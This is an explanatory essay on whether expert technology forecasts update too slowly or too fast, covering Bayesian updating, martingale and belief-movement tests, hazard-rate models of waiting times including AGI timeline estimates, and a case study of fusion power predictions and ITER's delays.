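# Why Expert Forecasts About Technology Update Too Slowly or Too Fast

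## What does it mean to update too slowly or too fast?

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, how well it will work or how many people will use it. Governments consult these estimates when they fund research, and companies consult them when they decide what to build. Many of the estimates come from experts in the field, who have to keep revising them as prototypes succeed or fail, funding rises or falls, and target dates pass.

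An *update* is a change to a forecast in response to new evidence or the passing of time. Forecasters *underreact* when they change a forecast less than the evidence warrants. Their later revisions then tend to go in the same direction, because they are still catching up. Forecasters *overreact* when they change a forecast more than the evidence warrants, and their later revisions tend to reverse the change.

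Fusion power and self-driving cars have taken longer than many of their developers promised, while programs that play Go and predict the shapes of proteins arrived sooner than many specialists expected. Wrong forecasts like these don't by themselves show that the forecasters updated too slowly or too fast, because a forecast can turn out wrong even when the forecaster handled every piece of evidence well. It takes a little probability theory to tell such forecasts from ones that were updated badly.

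Forecasts about a technology usually come in one of two forms. In a probability forecast, the forecaster gives the chance that something will happen by a set date, such as a 20% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040. In a date forecast, the forecaster gives the year by which the event has a set chance of happening. This is usually the *median date*, when that chance reaches 50%. Someone who gives the fusion plant a 20% chance by 2040, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2090 has a median date of 2055. If the plant starts selling electricity in 2039, that median date was sixteen years too late, even though the forecaster had given a 20% chance of it happening by 2040.

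### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The evidence enters through its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is then a multiplication:

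new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecaster who gives the fusion plant a 20% chance of meeting its deadline learns that engineers have unveiled a working prototype. The forecaster thinks a prototype had a 60% chance of appearing this year if the plant will meet its deadline, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds from 1/4 to 3/4. Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

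So the prototype more than doubles the forecast, but the plant is still more likely to miss the deadline than to meet it. To justify raising the forecast to 80%, the prototype would have to be sixteen times as probable if the plant meets the deadline as if it misses.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes the two errors by putting an exponent on the likelihood ratio. With an exponent of one half, the forecaster treats a ratio of 3 as if it were about 1.7 and only goes up to 30%. With an exponent of 2, the forecaster treats it as 9 and goes up to 69%. Estimating the 60% and the 20% is harder than the arithmetic, because nobody can look them up.

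### Why predictable revisions reveal an error

Before the year begins, the same forecaster can work out how the forecast might change. There is a 20% chance that the plant is on course. A prototype would appear in 60% of those cases and 20% of the others, so its overall chance is 28%. The forecast will rise to 43% if the prototype appears and fall to 11% if it does not. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their chances of 28% and 72%, is the original 20%.

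A rational forecaster's probability for an event should equal the probability they expect to give it in the future, which is called the *martingale property*. Suppose a forecaster says 20% today but expects, on average, to say 30% next year. They already have the reasons for the extra ten points, because they used them to predict next year's figure, so today's forecast should be 30%.

Even so, the direction of a rational forecaster's next revision can be predictable, though people often assume otherwise. In the prototype example, the forecast has a 72% chance of falling. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a starker case in a 2023 essay on how worry about AI ought to change over time. A voter who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 1% chance that the voter's confidence falls to zero balances the 99% chance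 that it rises by one point.

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) applies the point to questions of the form "will this happen by that date?". A forecast that goes 10%, 9%, 8% as weeks pass without the event can be sound, because less time remains for the event to happen, and the forecast would rise sharply if it did. A steady drift in one forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is updating too slowly.

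The rule implies, as Carlsmith notes, that you should never give more than a 50% chance to your own probability doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its growing tenfold. Carlsmith had once put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the dangerous kind of system would exist by then at 65%. Together those figures imply a risk of about 8% given that such systems exist. Carlsmith then imagined facing one, expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that the 5% had been too low. He reached this conclusion without new evidence about AI, by comparing his current probability with the one he expected to hold later.

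### Wrong forecasts, biased forecasts and faulty revisions

Suppose the fusion plant opens on time. The person who said 20% leaned the wrong way, but events with a one-in-five chance do happen, so the forecast may still have been rational. Bronfman points out in *Rationality in Hindsight* that time therefore settles some disputes about the future but not others, because people whose predictions failed can still maintain that the prediction was the rational one given the information they had.

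A bias shows up only across many forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. If a forecaster gives fifty events a 20% chance each and twenty-five of them happen, the forecasts were too low as a set, even though each one is defensible on its own.

Faulty updating is a separate failure, and checking calibration may not reveal it. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a forecaster who forgets everything but the latest piece of news, which she interprets correctly. Her forecasts keep jumping around, yet they are well calibrated because each is correct given the latest news alone. The opposite case is at least as common in arguments about technology. Someone starts with a poor estimate, weighs all later evidence properly, and is still wrong for years.

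Calibration can still help if the analyst compares people's first forecasts on a question with their later ones, as Lewis suggests. If the first forecasts are well calibrated and the later ones grow steadily more underconfident, with events given a 70% chance happening 85% of the time, the forecasters are probably updating too little as information comes in. The comparison requires a long record of forecasts on many questions.

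### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin found a way to check revisions without knowing what the evidence was or what it deserved. Their idea is that a person who keeps changing her mind ought, on average, to be learning something. They measure *belief movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability over time, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For any rational forecaster, whatever the source of the news:

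average belief movement = average fall in p(1 − p)

When a question runs until everyone knows the answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so average movement over the whole question must equal the uncertainty at the start.

Consider a 20% forecast that stays put until the day the outcome is known. Initial uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the event happens, the forecast jumps from 0.2 to 1, and movement is 0.8² = 0.64. If it does not, the forecast drops from 0.2 to 0, and movement is 0.2² = 0.04. The first happens one time in five and the second four times in five:

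0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

Adding news along the way changes the path of a forecast without changing its average total movement. In the prototype example, average movement in the first step is about 0.02, and average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.14. The remaining 0.14 of average movement comes later.

This is because, for a single step from p to a new value q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). By the martingale property, p − q averages zero, so the whole expression does too. The formula also shows that excess movement means forecasts tend to slide back towards 50% after straying from it, as they do when people overreact, while too little movement means they tend to keep moving away from 50%, as they do when people underreact.

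The 20% example also shows why one large revision doesn't prove that a forecaster updates badly. A flawless forecaster will jump from 20% to 100% on one in five such questions. That jump produces four times the average movement, so a critic could wrongly take it as proof that the forecaster had reacted too slowly. On the other four questions, the forecast falls to 0% and movement is a quarter of the average, which the same critic might mistake for complacency.

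Forecasts on a single question can give strong evidence that someone updated too much, but only if the forecasts moved a great deal. If movement is measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which is about eleven swings of fifty points each. No equivalent test on a single question can identify someone who updated too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe. As days pass without one, a rational observer's forecast rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, so total movement is close to zero. Forecasts about a technology that will succeed unless some component fails could follow the same smooth path, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish them from a stubborn forecaster's.

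The comparison becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers gave on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20% more than the volunteers' gains in certainty justified. Random error in the stated numbers could also produce excess movement, but it would need an implausibly large standard deviation, about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. Volunteers also differed consistently in this tendency. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

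Two other data sets were closer to the rational benchmark of 1. A baseball website's algorithm, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, scored 0.93, so its estimates moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair scored 1.046, or 1.012 once the economists removed very small trades.

We can't tell from a score of 1.2 which mental error produced it. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters who gave new evidence an exponent of 1.15 scored 1.16. Forecasters who read the evidence correctly but slightly discounted their earlier view, with an exponent of 0.95 on the old odds, scored 1.14. The second group is forgetting what it knew rather than overreacting to news, so it would need a different remedy. The volunteers were also answering questions about world politics, and were paid for taking part but not for accuracy. Their 20% is good evidence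 that intelligent people can revise too much, but poor evidence about engineers forecasting a reactor twenty years away.

### Testing errors against revisions

Under the martingale property, nothing a forecaster already knows should predict the average size or direction of the next revision, so anything they know can be used as a test. Augenblick and Rabin use the current forecast's distance from 50%. Another test uses the current forecast itself. If high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the forecaster is becoming more entrenched in their existing view. *Martingale Score* (2025) looks for that pattern in language models answering questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Polymarket, a betting market. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test and the movement comparison to AI agents.

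The oldest way to test whether forecasters update too slowly or too fast uses their own past revisions. William Nordhaus is credited with making this a general test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecast already contains all the available information, past revisions should predict neither later revisions nor the final error. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, an earlier work by Nordhaus and Durlauf, had followed successive forecasts of the same event through about 1,200 adjustments. The 1987 paper covered forecasts of the wider economy, oil prices and energy consumption, which is about as close to technology as this early literature comes. In fifty of its fifty-one tests, one revision tended to follow another in the same direction, the pattern expected from underreaction.

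Economists now often run the test as a regression, which fits a straight line through many past forecasts:

forecast error = a + b × latest revision

The error is the outcome minus the forecast. For a probability forecast, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The constant a measures any steady bias, such as forecasts that run too low whether or not they were just revised. The slope b measures how the error varies with the latest revision. If b is zero, the revision does not help predict the remaining error. If b is positive, forecasts tend to be still too low after an upward revision, which is underreaction. If b is negative, they tend to be too high after one, which is overreaction.

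Suppose a is zero, the slope b is 0.5, and a forecaster has just raised an estimate by ten points. On average, the outcome will be five points above the new estimate, so the forecaster should have raised it by fifteen. If b is −0.5, the forecaster should have raised it by only five.

A positive slope in a group's average does not show that any member of the group underreacts. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) shows that if a share λ of forecasters misses the news in each period and everyone else responds to it perfectly, the slope is λ/(1 − λ). If half the group misses the news, b is 1, and the average moves half as far as it should. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) reports that in surveys of economists, individuals typically overreact while their average underreacts. The median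 in a survey of technologists could also move slowly even if many of them overreact.

Noise can also mislead in the other direction, by making forecasts appear to overreact. This happens when a few careless entries push a forecast up today and it recovers tomorrow. The LessWrong post *is metaculus slow to update* compared successive changes in Metaculus forecasts and found that they tended to reverse on questions with few predictions. On questions with the most predictions, changes tended slightly to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.1, estimated by eye. Noise on the questions with few predictions would explain the difference. It would also mean that any real slowness to update is visible only on questions with enough predictions for the noise to average out.

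### Technologies that arrive only once

All these tests average over many questions, but a given technology arrives only once. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement across all the questions reaches at least 3. A question that starts at 20% contributes 0.16 on average, so an analyst would need about nineteen such questions, each followed until it resolves. For questions that start at 5%, the number is more than sixty. Asking more experts about the same technology does not make up for having too few questions. The experts all react to the same prototypes and missed deadlines, so a hundred forecasts of one reactor are much closer to one observation than to a hundred.

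Revisions to expected dates are harder to judge than revisions to probabilities. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which gives their revisions a natural scale, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster who received the right sort of news. Judging the revisions therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. If someone expects a technology in 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, the squared shifts in that expected date should add up, on average, to 100 by the time the technology arrives, and a single ten-year shift contributes 100 by itself. With a standard deviation of thirty years, the average total is 900, so the same shift contributes a ninth of it. Surveys that publish only a median date do not report this uncertainty. The martingale property also does not apply directly to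 a median, because a median is not an average. The median can drift later without any mistake simply because the technology has not arrived.

An expert who ignores every result from rival laboratories but handles everything else correctly still passes the movement test, because her forecasts match those of a rational person who never received those results. This is a serious limitation when the question is whether specialists are slow to notice things. A long record also doesn't guarantee that a habit will last. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that the relation between revisions and errors in inflation forecasts shifts from one period to another.

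For a single technology, the analyst has to judge how much a prototype or a missed deadline should have changed the forecast, given only what was known at the time. Reasonable people will disagree about this. If two analysts both start at 20%, and one gives the prototype a likelihood ratio of 2 while the other gives it a ratio of 6, they will correctly calculate new probabilities of 33% and 60%.

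## How far should the expected date move when a technology does not arrive?

The evidence technology forecasters get most often is that another year has passed without the technology arriving. This should change their forecasts, but forecasters who start with the same median date can rationally change them by very different amounts. After thirty years without the technology, one may still expect to wait thirty more, while another expects to wait sixty and a third expects to wait seven.

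They differ because they make different assumptions about the *hazard rate*, the chance that a technology that has not yet arrived will do so in the next short period. The rate might stay level if success depends on a lucky discovery, but it should rise if engineers are working through a plan of roughly known length.

Whatever the assumption, the update works the same way. The forecaster takes the chance they originally gave to the technology still being absent at some later date, and divides it by the chance they gave to its being absent now:

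chance of s more empty years after T empty years = (chance of no arrival by year T + s) / (chance of no arrival by year T)

The median wait is the value of s that makes this one half.

### Three forecasters who all said thirty years

Suppose the first forecaster is sure that the hazard rate is constant and knows its value. A median of 30 years means a rate of about 2.3% a year, and the chance of no arrival by year t is 2^(−t/30). After 10 years without arrival, the chance of s more such years is 2^(−(10+s)/30) divided by 2^(−10/30), which is 2^(−s/30). The median remaining wait therefore stays at 30 years for as long as the technology does not arrive. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that a constant rate is the only assumption with this "memoryless" property.

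The second forecaster also thinks the rate is constant but doesn't know what it is. This forecaster's prior, the belief held before any evidence comes in, is an exponential distribution over possible rates, with an average of 1 in 30 a year and higher rates steadily less plausible than lower ones. Averaged over all those rates, the chance that the technology has not arrived by year t is 30/(30 + t). Each year without arrival is evidence that the technology is harder than it looked, so the median remaining wait grows. After 10 years without arrival, the chance of waiting at least s more years is 40/(40 + s), and the median remaining wait is 40 years. After 30 years, the chance is 60/(60 + s), and the median is 60 years.

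The third forecaster expects arrival around year 30, with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 10 years. Year 10 is two standard deviations early, so the chance that the technology has not arrived by then is 97.7%. Half of that probability, 48.9%, lies after year 30.3, so the median remaining wait at year 10 is about 20 years. The chance that the technology has not arrived by year 30 is 50%. Half of that probability lies after year 36.7, so the median remaining wait at year 30 is about 7 years.

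| Assumption | Median wait after 10 empty years | Median wait after 30 empty years | Median date after 10, then 30, empty years | Chance of arrival by year 30, after 10 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant rate | 30 years | 30 years | Year 40, then 60 | 37% |
| Unknown constant rate | 40 years | 60 years | Year 50, then 90 | 33% |
| Bell curve | 20 years | 7 years | Year 30, then 37 | 49% |

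All three dates move later, though none of the forecasters has made a mistake. The last column is a stricter test of a forecast, because the chance of meeting a fixed deadline must fall as years pass without the technology arriving. For the known rate, with 20 years remaining, that chance is 1 − 2^(−20/30), or 37%. A forecaster who still gives a 50% chance of arrival by year 30 needs to cite new evidence in its favor.

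Knowing the rate and not knowing it are two ends of a range. Schultheis and colleagues give a formula for a wider family of priors, the gamma distributions, in which α measures how firmly the forecaster already believes in a particular rate. Their formula implies that each year without the technology adds 2^(1/α) − 1 years to the median wait. This is a full year when α = 1 (the exponential prior) and about ten weeks when α = 4. As α grows, the forecaster behaves more like someone who knows the rate.

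### Laplace's rule and its starting point

The second forecaster's reasoning goes back to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), after S successes in T trials. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the following year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

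Davidson rejected that answer because the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. When he replaced the 50% with 1 in 300, 64 years without AGI lowered the annual chance only to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Someone who expected a long wait from the start therefore learns little from early years without success.

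He also questioned whether to count each year as one trial. If each trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, the central estimate doubles to 8%, and if it is an increase in computing power, the estimate is 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so future years would contain more trials than past ones. By the same reasoning, a decade in which the technology does not arrive should move a forecast less if the field had hardly any funding than if people worked on it intensely.

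Even when effort is steady, the forecast from Laplace's rule depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is two-thirds if the past decade counts as one trial, but 52% if it counts as ten. Their corrected rule makes the chance of t more empty years 1/(1 + t/T) after T empty ones, whatever the unit. The median remaining wait therefore equals the time already waited. The plasma physicist Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, describes the same pattern in six decades of promises about fusion, which put reactors ten years away when the programmes were ten years old and thirty years away when they were thirty.

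This is the second forecaster's formula without the initial thirty years of belief. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

### Choosing a model, and doubting it

People can be good at picking the right shape of distribution when they know the subject. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, gave 350 undergraduates a single fact, such as a man's age or a film's takings so far, and asked them to predict the eventual total. The best guess for a film is about one and a half times its takings so far, whatever they are. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve, so the best guess is a few more years for a 75-year-old and nearly sixty more for an 18-year-old. The students' median answers matched the best guesses for films, lifespans and three other kinds of quantity.

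They did worse on the reigns of pharaohs, where they had the right shape but thought a typical reign was longer than it was. Technology forecasters are closer to that position, or in a worse one, since nobody has watched thousands of fusion programmes from start to finish. (The numbers in the study don't carry over directly either, because it assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment and has not been watching since the beginning.)

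A forecaster who can't choose between models can assign each a weight and update the weights as years pass without an arrival, as Davidson does with his. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the three models in the table. Reaching year 30 without an arrival leaves the weights unchanged, because each model gave that a 50% chance. Reaching year 50 without one cuts the bell curve's weight from a third to about 3%, because it gave a wait that long only a 2% chance, compared with 31% for the known rate and 37.5% for the unknown one.

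The median remaining wait under this mixed forecast falls from 30 years at the start to 24 after 10 years without the technology and 18 after 30, then jumps to 44 after 50. Every step follows from Bayes' rule, though to an outsider the sequence looks like decades of complacency followed by panic. The forecaster who sticks with the bell curve does worse, and at year 60 would still say the technology was about two years away.

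Some technologies may never arrive. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through a similar problem, in which a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 33%, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. A sceptic can therefore be right that repeated failure makes success less likely overall, while an enthusiast is right that the next attempt has the best chance yet. The chance for the next drawer rises because the number of drawers is limited, and in most research programmes nobody knows whether the number of approaches left to try is limited too.

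### Why the median date can drift

The forecaster with the known rate today gives a 50% chance that the technology will arrive by year 30. There is a 20.6% chance that it will arrive within ten years, which would raise the probability of arrival by year 30 to 100%, and a 79.4% chance that it won't, which would lower that probability to 37%. The weighted average is 50%, as the martingale property requires for the probability of a fixed event.

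The same calculation for the median date gives a different result. If the technology arrives within ten years, it does so at year 4.8 on average, and if it doesn't, the median date moves to year 40:

0.206 × 4.8 + 0.794 × 40 = 32.7

So this forecaster should expect their median date to move later by 2.7 years on average, with a 79% chance that it moves ten years later. They can't correct for this by announcing year 32.7 today, because the chance of arrival by then is more than 50%.

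The mean date does satisfy the rule. It is 43.3 today, and it will either rise to 53.3 or fall to the actual arrival date. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 43.3. Lewis notes that forecasts of the year something will happen are often lopsided in this way, with a hard limit on one side and a long tail on the other.

The forecaster who does not know the rate cannot use even the mean wait, because very slow rates remain probable enough to make it infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the same kind of tail in a model of AI systems that accelerate AI research. Among the cases where runaway growth is certain, the median wait is 17.3 months, but uncertainty about how strongly research accelerates further research makes the expected wait infinite.

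### When progress shortens the wait but the date still slips

So far the forecasters have learned only that the technology hasn't arrived. Davidson's framework has the same limitation by design, and he acknowledges that it leaves out how close the field is and how fast it is moving, which some people consider the most important evidence.

Suppose a technology needs a working prototype and then a commercial version, and that each stage has the same known, constant hazard rate. For the overall median to be 30 years, that rate must be about 5.6% a year, which gives each stage a median of 12.4 years. (Medians of successive stages don't simply add up.) Twenty years pass without a commercial version:

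- If the prototype has just worked, only one stage remains. The median wait is 12.4 years and the median date is year 32.
- If there is still no prototype, both stages remain. The wait is 30 years again and the date is year 50.
- If the developer keeps its work secret, an outsider should think it slightly more likely than not that a prototype exists. The wait is about 20 years and the date is year 40.

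In the first case, the prototype has cut the expected remaining wait from 30 years to 12, but the expected arrival date has still slipped by two years. The prototype would have had to work before about year 17.6 to bring that date forward. A critic who looked only at the expected date would record a delay, even though the engineers would be right to say they were much closer.

The milestone helps only if the forecaster knows what remains after it. Davidson tried models in which a technology requires several steps and nobody knows how many are done. The annual chance of success started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler framework, because the models allow for the possibility that only one step remains. Frequent tests can supply the missing information. Hundreds of spacecraft now use electric propulsion,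 but Turchi recalls that people used to make the thirty-years-away joke about it too, until quick, repeated trials gave engineers a measure of progress other than elapsed time.

### What a forecaster has to publish

Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, shows how much uncertainty a median date can leave out when it is published alone. The example is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year is 2028 and its median is 2030, but the 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks most listeners who heard only the median, "four years", would take it to mean between three and five.

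It would help if forecasters published even two more numbers, the years by which they give a 25% and a 75% chance of arrival. For the forecasters in the table, these are years 12 and 60 with the known rate, 10 and 90 with the unknown rate, and 23 and 37 with the bell curve. With the full distribution, anyone can work out how far the date should move if nothing happens. Any further movement has to come from news or a change of mind. If the forecaster with the unknown rate announces a median wait of 55 more years after 10 years without the technology, 40 of those 55 years follow from the original forecast and the other 15 need an explanation.

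To judge that explanation, readers also need to know which milestones the forecaster expected, when they expected them, and how much funding and effort they assumed. In the prototype example, the forecaster could say in advance that the expected date will be year 32 if a prototype first works in year 20, and year 50 if none has worked by then. Otherwise a slip from year 30 to year 50 is almost impossible to assess. The same revision is correct after 10 years without the technology if the forecaster treats the rate of arrival as unknown, after 20 years without a prototype if they use the two-stage model, and after about 47 years if they use a bell curve.

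## Did fusion researchers learn from missed dates?

Fusion researchers have been publishing arrival dates for power plants since at least the 1960s, and no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Their forecasts changed as those dates passed, with the expected wait growing until the early 2000s and then shrinking. It is harder to tell whether they changed for good reasons, because the forecasts came from different people, described different events and often depended on funding that never came.

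### What counts as arrival

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most experiments heat hydrogen into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose their electrons, and either hold it in place with magnets or crush it with lasers. The first milestone is scientific energy gain, when the fuel releases more energy than the machine delivers to it. A power plant has to make more electricity than the whole site uses, which is much harder. A demonstration plant would do this and supply a grid. A commercial plant would also have to sell its electricity at a price customers will pay.

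The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached scientific gain in December 2022, meaning that the fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. Its best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), the physicist John Holdren estimates that this would make about 5 megajoules of electricity, an eightieth of what the shot used. A forecast of "net energy by 2025" was therefore correct if it meant scientific gain, but off by a factor of 80 if it meant net electricity. Measured by electricity, the best result from a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic fusion machine, fell short by a factor of about 70.

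Forecasters and people who collect forecasts often blur these milestones. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) reviewed 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. The forecasts they collected for a demonstration plant include a 2006 article whose author only expected engineers to finish designing one within twenty years, and a 2020 article that gave 2035 as the earliest date for a sustained fusion reaction rather than for a power plant.

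### Forty years of "years away"

Takeda and colleagues searched for phrases such as "years away" and recorded the number of years given in each publication, taking the midpoint when an author gave a range. They then sorted the forecasts by hand into those for a demonstration plant and those for commercial power. Straight lines fitted to the two groups slope gently downwards, but neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21 and 0.17). Curves fit better, with the expected wait peaking at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant and at 53.0 years in 2001 for commercial power.

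They conclude that fusion really is getting closer, and at an accelerating pace. Adding the waits on their demonstration curve to the years in which people gave them makes that conclusion look less secure:

| Year of forecast | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Between 1992 and 2012, the expected date moved later by 29 years. It then did not change for ten years, so the wait shrank by ten years. That is better than another delay, but anyone who kept repeating "2040" without looking at the evidence would have produced the same improvement.

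The data are also rough. About a dozen of the entries are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, and one is a book whose author quoted the fifty-year version to dispel it. (The usual number in the joke follows the same curve: fifty from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018.) Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic. They also averaged over different authors, so the curve could bend because new people joined the debate, even if nobody changed their mind. Takeda has a commercial interest in the optimistic reading, as a co-founder and the chief strategist of the fusion start-up Kyoto Fusioneering (Gizmodo, *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*).

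The review starts too late to cover the early predictions. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints one from February 1968, when David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. If development had started on time, fusion would have reached the grid between roughly 1993 and 2003, 25 to 35 years after the prediction. Half a century after Rose's prediction, Temming reported that optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040, at least 22 years away.

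### How much does money excuse?

Many fusion researchers answer that the old dates were conditional on funding. The best evidence for this is ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration. (A D. Rose of MIT is among the advisers it thanks.) The planners gave no single date. They set out five levels of effort, each with its own target for a demonstration reactor:

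| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Level research | Perhaps never | No total |

The middle three programmes cost about the same in total, so the choice was mostly about how quickly to spend. For 1982, the reference case required $755 million and the moderate case $403 million. Actual US funding fell well below the reference path. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan writes that the 1970s energy crisis brought a surge of money, but budgets collapsed once oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and the programme then stagnated for twenty years.

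The 1976 planners have a good defence. Their 1998 date depended on funding, and they said in advance what would happen without it. The funding did not come, so nobody can score the date as a wrong forecast.

Low funding does much less to excuse missed dates from people who gave only a year. Anyone who says "fusion in twenty years" is also forecasting the budgets for those twenty years, and after a decade of small budgets, the date should already allow for more of them. Almost none of the quotations that Takeda and colleagues list include a funding condition.

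The 1976 plan also looks overconfident about the physics. Under the reference budget, the planners projected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. They gave no date for the case in which results were bad enough to force a reassessment in 1982. The two projected dates were only ten years apart, even though the reactor would have to follow three other machines that nobody had yet built.

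ITER is a useful test of the excuse, because its backers kept paying. It is a large experimental tokamak in southern France, a joint project of China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the US. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to around €15 billion in 2010, and the latest delay added another €5 billion. The dates still slipped. In 2011 managers moved the first plasma from 2016 to 2019, and a year later they moved it to 2020. In 2016 they chose 2025. In 2024 they dropped the first-plasma test and said that research would start in 2034. The target dates in these four announcements were 8, 8, 9 and 10 years away.

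The squares of the slips up to 2016, which were three, one and five years, add up to 35. That total would be ordinary for a rational forecaster whose first estimate had a standard deviation of about six years, so a fair announcement in early 2011 would have been "five years from now, give or take six". The last slip, of nine years, is harder to count because the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete than the one planned for 2025. For milestones in both schedules, ITER (2024) gives a delay of about three years for full magnetic energy and four years, from 2035 to 2039, for fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel the machine is designed to use.

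The causes of ITER's delay included the pandemic, which would have been hard to predict, cracked cooling pipes, and a halt by the French nuclear regulator. But ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says it had been "clear" since 2020 that the 2025 date was out of reach, and the new schedule did not appear until 2024. He also conceded, in Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, that managers could have foreseen some of the manufacturing and assembly risks better. For four years, people inside the project had reason to disbelieve the official date. This is a clearer case of slow updating than anything in the review of publications, though it concerns ITER's public announcements, not its engineers' private views.

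### Which model of waiting fits

None of the three models of waiting (an unknown constant rate, a known one and a bell curve) matches the whole demonstration curve. From 1992 to 2002 the wait grew by nine years, close to what would be expected with an unknown rate. From 2002 to 2012 it hardly changed, as with a known rate. From 2012 to 2022 it fell by ten years, as with a bell curve whose centre is still far off. It looks as if the field had replaced its old timetable with a new one aimed at 2040. Several of the latest entries are official programmes with that target, including Britain's planned STEP plant and a US plan for a pilot plant.

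Turchi's rule, that the wait equals the age of the programme, works for commercial power up to about 2001, when research was roughly fifty years old and the curve peaked at 53. It fails after that. By 2022 the rule would have given about seventy years, while the 2022 publications in the review gave between 8 and 28. (Turchi, who works at a fusion company himself, said it could be more than fifty.)

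Turchi suspects that early predictions about a technology owe more to enthusiasm than to hard facts. He may be right, but the pattern he describes can't establish it, because a careful forecaster who knew only how many years had passed without a reactor would have announced the same dates as a repeatedly disappointed enthusiast. The careful forecaster fits fusion researchers less well, though, because they claimed to have more information. They had roadmaps, with named machines in a set order, and people with a trustworthy roadmap should see the wait get shorter. When it kept getting longer, the right conclusion was that the roadmaps were poor guides. By the early 2000s, the published waits had lengthened enough to suggest that many people had reached that conclusion.

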